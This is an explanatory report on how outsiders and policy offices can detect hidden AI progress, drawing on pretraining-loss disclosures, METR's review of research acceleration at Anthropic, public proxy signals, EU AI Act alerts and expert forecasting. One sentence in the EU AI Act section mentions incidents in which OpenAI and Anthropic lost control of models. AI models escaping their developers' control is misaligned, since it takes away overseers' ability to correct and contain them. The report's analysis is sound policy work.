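Outsiders can test only the models a company lets them use and count only the papers its researchers publish. Leading AI companies keep some of their best models and methods to themselves, so an important advance may not show up in test results or paper counts until months later.

The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that its Map of Science covers only public documents and may give a poor view of trade secrets and commercially sensitive research. The Observatory cannot tell how much unpublished research exists or how much it would change the map, so nobody can correct the counts for what is missing.

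### What companies stopped publishing

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. The report was based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. The company was still publishing hundreds of papers a year, so a count of its papers could have looked normal even if the most important ones were late or missing.

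Reasoning models are an example of how secrecy delays detection. OpenAI released the first version of its o1 model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method about four months later, in January 2025, but competitors won't always publish one so soon. Most of the surge in "reasoning" papers that Khanbayov and Kurban found came in 2025, after customers could already use such models.

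A drop in published papers is sometimes a sign of secret research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the work had become secret. The Map of Science gives the percentage of each cluster's papers that have an author from industry, so an office could save those figures and look for sharp falls. But companies also stop publishing on methods they have abandoned, and the percentage would change slowly because it covers five years of papers.

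### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an unusual internal record of the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text.

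To measure the loss, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains:

loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this quantity "log-perplexity".

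OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On average (geometric mean), the three models gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

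Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (equivalent to a probability of about 50%), but the loss alone doesn't show which abilities to expect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How METR got a factor of seven

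In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. They left an unreleased model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

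The factor of seven is less certain than the fact that the loss fell faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the earlier slope is small. If the loss had fallen by 0.03 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the same recent slope would be only 5.2 times as steep.

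The earlier slope may also be unusually low. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once.

Suppose a company's researchers find improvements each year that would lower the loss by 0.04, but the company can't use any of them for three years. If it applies all four years' improvements in the fourth year, the loss will fall by 0.16 that year, even though the research never sped up.

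Data from Anthropic give this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different datasets, so their figures can't be compared directly.

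Measurement problems could also affect the slopes. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new system divides a text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, for example, the loss per token would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 for a model that predicts the whole text equally well. Without a correction, a change like this would make progress before 2026 look too slow. The test set was also small. Because it consists of code, adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without an equal improvement on other kinds of text.

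The chart also omits the computing power used to train each model, which Raschka would like to see. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

### Why benchmarks show no matching break

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 matching the one in loss. If loss fully measured what models can do, their benchmark results should also have begun to improve faster then.

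Much of a model's improvement after pretraining does not show up in its loss. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, and it can learn to reason at length before answering. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

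A hypothesis from METR researchers may explain the missing break. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer, and that progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress might then have come mainly from reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, with no sudden change in the total. They published the hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than METR's main reports.

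Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress the loss fails to show in open models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Someone who tracked only the loss would therefore miss perhaps half of recent progress in open models. The figure may differ for the leading companies' private models.

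OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but not that its models' overall abilities improved seven times as fast.

### How much AI is speeding up research

METR studied progress inside Anthropic more broadly, spending eleven weeks there from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

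| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Adding the recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that reading hard to defend.

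METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic's pace without that contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025, so the company may have been getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. In that case, Anthropic's acceleration could be a one-time change that other companies had already been through. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025. Its estimates of progress in training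 methods might help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic redacted them.

OpenAI's evidence, in *Research acceleration* (2026), is mostly about how its researchers work. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday in its research organisation. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Experiments per researcher also rose, but so did the available computing power.

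### Motives and outside checks

A company may overstate how fast its research is advancing to impress investors and recruits, or understate it to avoid alerting competitors, alarming governments or triggering commitments in its own safety policy. Which is more likely depends on the audience.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was more reassuring than the private one. In public, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning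 threshold.

OpenAI's disclosure is more credible because it helped the company's competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give them a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers the need for shared safety measures more important. He also wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Such limits would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which improves models without lowering the loss much, so the loss would become a worse guide to progress.

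Evaluators with internal access can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its data. For example, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. Access also let METR examine models that outsiders could not test.

The public still has to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for future access. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed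 the team member's work.

### Substitute public signals

An office without internal access can look for traces of private research elsewhere.

| Signal | What it could reveal | When it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | New priorities | Often before the work starts | Shows plans, not results |
| Patents | Particular methods | Usually 18 months after filing | Companies can keep methods secret instead |
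| Computing capacity | How large future training runs could be | Often a year or more ahead, during construction | Doesn't show how well a company uses it |
| Public code | How quickly developers work | Within days | Covers only projects a company chooses to open |
| Revenue | Whether customers find models useful | Months after release | Also depends on price and competition |
| Product releases | Measured performance | Weeks or months after a company has the model | Excludes models kept inside the company |

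A hiring surge can mean a company is behind. In 2025, for example, Meta offered AI researchers very large pay packages after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. Hiring may also become less informative as AI agents do more of the work.

Computing capacity is a useful early sign of a company's ambition, but an office that relied on it could have missed the change at Anthropic, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

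Public code provides more direct evidence of how developers work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged code requiring very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. However, research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents more than doubled what an individual researcher could do.

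The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no company's growth rate has risen. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue will grow 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

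Product releases are the strongest of these signals because outsiders can measure what a new model does. A model that performs far above the previous trend is evidence that something changed inside the company, even if no paper explains it. The advance happened before the release, but the release date does not show how long before.

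## Using these signals in horizon scanning and policy

Analysts in horizon-scanning offices usually remove errors from a list of fast-growing topics before specialists judge what is left. Someone then writes a briefing for officials.

### From automated list to expert review

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, publishes lists of "weak signals", meaning early signs of emerging technologies. It listed 75 for 2020, and the Joint Research Centre's next report had 93 for 2021. Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, list 221, which they found as follows:

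1. Software extracts words and phrases from about 11 million papers published from 2015 to 2021 and merges variant spellings.
2. It searches the Scopus database for each term and collects the matching papers from 1996 to 2023.
3. It ranks the terms by "activeness", the percentage of a term's papers that appeared in the last three years.
4. Analysts remove errors, while software helps discard terms whose papers have little in common, such as papers that share only the name of a conference.
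5. Analysts improve the search for each remaining term and run it again on papers, patents and EU research grants.
6. Software groups the signals by theme, and analysts check the result.

Activeness is easy to understand, but it doesn't adjust for the growth of the field. If a field's output grows by 5% a year, a topic growing at the same rate has an activeness of 18%. If the field grows by 25% a year, the figure is 49%. Ranking topics by activeness across all of science therefore favours ordinary AI topics over ordinary topics in slower-growing fields.

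The first step also limits how new a signal can be. Since the vocabulary comes from papers published up to 2021, the software can't search for terms coined in 2022 or later.

Eulaerts and colleagues say the fifth step is tedious but necessary, because an old technology can look new when researchers rename it. Some doubtful cases remain on the list. Laser powder bed fusion, a method of 3D printing metal, dates from the 1990s, though the report justifies including it by citing recent advances such as printing with several materials. The list also includes "industry 5.0", a broad label that the Commission itself promoted in 2021, so a scan can detect the influence of its own institution's policies.

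Georgetown's method starts with research papers from the organisation that wants the advice. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, tried it for the US Department of Defense. They found papers by the department's researchers in 34,387 of the 85,643 clusters in the Map of Science. They then measured how fast each cluster had grown and how often papers in other clusters cited it, chose a short list, and discussed the list with experts.

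To make the list, a cluster needed a central or highly cited paper from the department and at least one departmental paper that another cluster had cited. It also had to rank in the top fifth for citations from other clusters, and at least half of its papers had to be about AI. Seventeen clusters qualified, which was within the maximum of 20 that Probasco and Schoeberl had guessed experts could review.

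Six experts received the list a week before the meeting. They were most interested in a cluster on detecting forged images, which was largely new to them, and in eight clusters that together suggested progress in robot navigation. They learned nothing from a cluster on deep neural networks because it was too general. The automatically extracted key phrases were too vague, so the experts had to read titles and abstracts to tell what a cluster was about. Experts who had built large personal networks for scanning found the list less useful.

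Large language models were missing from the list, although the study appeared two years after the release of ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl point out that papers lag behind discoveries. Their conditions probably contributed too, since a cluster needed an influential paper from the department to qualify, and companies led the research on language models. The experts noticed the gap, but language models were already famous, and the experts would have been less likely to notice that an obscure topic was missing.

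A third method, linked to the US Navy, gives analysts a map to explore instead of a short list. Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*, divided about 14 million publications, patents and grants from 2014 to 2018 into 10,000 topics. Their software treats each document as a mixture of topics, so a paper on robot surgery can count partly towards robotics and partly towards medicine. It then fits a curve to each topic's yearly count:

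N = N0 × e^(kt)

Here N0 is the starting count, t is the time in years, and k is the best-fit growth rate. The yearly growth is e^k − 1, so a k of 0.3 means 35% a year.

Fitting a curve to all the years is safer than comparing the first with the last. If a topic has 10, 30, 31, 29 and 30 papers in five successive years, comparing only the first and last years gives growth of 32% a year, although the topic stopped growing after the second year. A curve fitted to all five gives about 14%, with a large error that shows steady growth describes the topic badly. But the curve uses counts rather than publication shares, so it has the same problem with fast-growing fields as activeness.

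Analysts name the topics by hand and ignore useless ones, such as a list of colours. They can compare countries with the "location quotient", a topic's share of one country's documents divided by its share of all documents. In the demonstration, deep learning for machine vision was the fastest-growing area, and China focused on it more than the United States did. This plausibly describes 2014 to 2018, but Javier and colleagues published it in 2022, so it doesn't show that the method gives early warning.

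### Alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act created a scientific panel that can send warnings directly to a regulator. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Under the European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

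*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must support an alert. The European Commission's AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act, for example by demanding information from the company or evaluating the model. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company.

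A surge in papers would rarely justify an alert, because an alert must concern a particular model and identify the company that provides it. The JRC helps run the panel's secretariat, so its staff could pass on weak signals, but the regulation doesn't require them to. The AI Office also does some scanning itself. On 16 November, it briefed another advisory body on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

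Staff numbers may limit how many alerts the AI Office can investigate. When the Commission gained the power to demand access to leading models on 2 August, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The panel has already contributed to enforcement without issuing a qualified alert, as far as the public record shows. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission's account of the 23 November meeting, reports that members supplied questions for the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The account mentions no qualified alert.

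### Effects on decisions

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation showing that an automated scan changed a policy decision, but there is evidence that officials receive the results. Eulaerts and colleagues report that weak signals fed into European Commission foresight on border control and nuclear safety. Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies at a very early stage of development*, added recommendations for policymakers to an earlier list of signals and found European vulnerabilities in 179 of them. SwissCore's *Foresight for the European Innovation Council* describes signals selected for that EU funding body based on novelty, relevance to its work and the EU's economic security.

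None of this evidence shows what officials would have done without the scan. Probasco and Schoeberl report that participants found the discussion worthwhile, but they do not report that the Department of Defense changed any plans, and they had no comparison group of experts who met without the list. The AI Act panel's questions did affect what a regulator asked, but incidents rather than publication counts prompted those questions.

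An office could run an inexpensive test of its influence by asking officials to write down, before and after a briefing, which topics they intend to fund or investigate. A stronger test would brief officials immediately on a randomly chosen half of the flagged topics and delay the rest by six months. If officials treated both groups of topics alike during those months, the briefings probably had little effect.

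### Turning a flag into a probability

Officials can use a flag more easily if it comes with a probability. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test on AI conference papers, the rule flagged 19 of the 30 topics that surged and 52 of the 193 that did not. About 27% of the flagged topics therefore surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a flag appears on topics that surge than on topics that don't:

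likelihood ratio = (19/30) / (52/193) = 2.35

To use it, the analyst converts the base rate to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability:

1. Odds before the flag: 30/193 = 0.155
2. Odds after the flag: 0.155 × 2.35 = 0.365
3. Probability: 0.365 / (1 + 0.365) = 27%

This equals the rule's precision, because both come from the same table. But a likelihood ratio can also be applied to a different base rate. If only 3.5% of topics surged and the ratio stayed the same, a flag would raise the probability to 8%. The absence of a flag lowers the probability. In the test, 11 of the 152 unflagged topics (7%) surged.

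The ratio is uncertain because the test was small. If the topics were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 3.4, which gives probabilities from 20% to 34%.

Suppose a second signal, such as a rise in outside use of a method's code, has a likelihood ratio of 3. If it is independent of the first, the odds become 0.365 × 3 = 1.10, and the probability rises to 52%. "Independent" here means that among topics that surge, the second signal is equally common in those the rule flagged and those it didn't, and that the same is true among topics that don't surge.

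Signals often fail this condition. Publicity can attract both papers and citations, so a heavily promoted topic may trigger two detectors even if the research hasn't advanced. The table illustrates this effect with invented rates for the second signal among the 71 flagged topics.

| Second signal | Appears in the 19 that surged | Appears in the 52 that did not | Ratio | Probability with both signals |
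|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 60% | 20% | 3 | 52% |
| Partly driven by the same publicity | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 39% |
| A copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 27% |

In the second row, publicity makes the signal more common among the surging topics, but it affects the false alarms more. The signal might still have a ratio of 3 across all 223 topics, so an analyst who measured it separately and multiplied the ratios would get 52% instead of 39%. An office can avoid this error by measuring how often the second signal appears among its past hits and false alarms.

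These probabilities also apply only to a surge in papers. To estimate the probability of a capability shift, an office would need to know how often flagged and unflagged topics later showed a lasting improvement in measured performance. Nobody seems to have collected those figures.

### When to act

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution, such as protecting crops from frost:

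act if p > C / L

Here p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would avoid if the event happened. If a precaution would prevent only half of the damage, L is that half. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing costs p × L on average.

Suppose an expert review of one topic costs €5,000, and reviewing a topic that later surges saves €50,000 in rushed work. A review is then worth its cost if the topic has more than a 10% chance of surging. The chance is 27% for flagged topics and 7% for unflagged ones, so the office should review only the flagged topics. The table compares the results for all 223 topics, assuming that a review always prevents the loss.

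| Policy | Cost of reviews | Losses from missed surges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | €0 | €1,500,000 | €1,500,000 |
| Review everything | €1,115,000 | €0 | €1,115,000 |
| Review flagged topics | €355,000 | €550,000 | €905,000 |

Reviewing only flagged topics saves €210,000 compared with reviewing everything. In this example, a flag changes the decision only if the threshold is between 7% and 27%. Above that range, a flag alone isn't enough to justify a review. Below it, the office should review every topic, as it would if a review cost only €1,000, which would put the threshold at 2%.

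A costly regulation will often have a higher threshold. If it would cost companies and regulators €400 million and prevent €500 million of harm, the threshold is 80%. Neither one flag nor two independent signals would justify it.

The probability compared with the threshold also has to be the probability of the harm. Suppose a topic has a 52% chance of surging, and a surging topic has a 30% chance of leading to the harm that the regulation would prevent. If the harm can't occur without a surge, its probability is about 16%. This is far below the 80% threshold, but if the regulation would prevent €10 billion of harm, the threshold would fall to 4% and the regulation would meet it.

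A low probability can justify an expensive measure if the potential loss is large enough. The decision then depends heavily on the estimates of harm and probability, which companies, campaigners and officials may all have reasons to exaggerate or minimise. An office should show how the decision would change under other plausible estimates.

Governments can also take steps between a review and a regulation, such as paying for independent tests or requiring companies to report certain results. These measures cost less than regulation, are easier to reverse, and produce evidence for the next decision. Waiting for that evidence is worthwhile only if the benefit of a better decision exceeds the expected harm from the delay.

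### The costs of false alarms and misses

Hype has led governments to spend heavily on AI that disappointed. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. It cost about $400 million and had little commercial success. Fear of falling behind helped supporters of AI win money in Britain, which set up the £350 million Alvey programme, and in the United States, which spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative. Those programmes did pay for some useful research.

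In a later case, a single hospital, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center, spent about $62 million on a project to recommend cancer treatments with IBM's Watson, then shelved it before using the system to treat patients. Watson was famous for winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which wasn't evidence that it could advise on cancer. The university's auditors criticised how the centre had bought and managed the project, but did not assess whether the technology worked.

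Missing a real shift can also cause problems. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act without specific rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper 11 months earlier. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations and settled much of the detail after ChatGPT's release. The obligations began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only a year later. Nobody can say how much harm earlier rules would have prevented, but the omission meant that legislators had to write the rules under pressure.

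False alarms are easier to see than missed shifts because someone has spent money on them. An office that studies only the topics it flagged will see its false alarms but not its misses, so it will tend to become too cautious about flagging. It should also check a random sample of unflagged topics each year.

### How well experts forecast AI

Expert review can correct a detector's mistakes only if the experts' judgement is good. Their forecasts of AI benchmark results have been poor, mostly because they expected too little progress.

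In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned experienced forecasters to predict AI progress. They expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions. However, they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

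The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other subjects. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%.

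These forecasts repeatedly erred in the same direction, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single surprise. The specialists did better than the superforecasters, which is a reason to include AI researchers in a review, but four related questions aren't enough to estimate the size of their advantage.

In a 2025 study by the same institute, most experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison, a model released that April had already done so. Simple trend lines can also underestimate progress, as the one for reasoning without written steps did for GPT-6 Astra.

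Experts have made the opposite mistake about AI's effects on work. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within 20 years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists a decade later, and a health ministry that had followed his advice would have made staff shortages worse.

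These examples suggest asking experts separately what score a system will reach and how many organisations will rely on it for a given task. A review panel that considers only adoption could miss a capability shift, but considering only scores could lead it to expect too much change in hospitals and offices.

The office should collect each expert's probabilities privately before any discussion, so that the most confident speaker doesn't sway the rest, and score them once the outcomes are known. If events the experts gave a 10% chance happened 30% of the time, the office could treat their next 10% as closer to 30%. To make that correction with any confidence, it would need dozens of questions, and these would have to be reasonably independent because a single unexpected advance can make many AI forecasts wrong at once.
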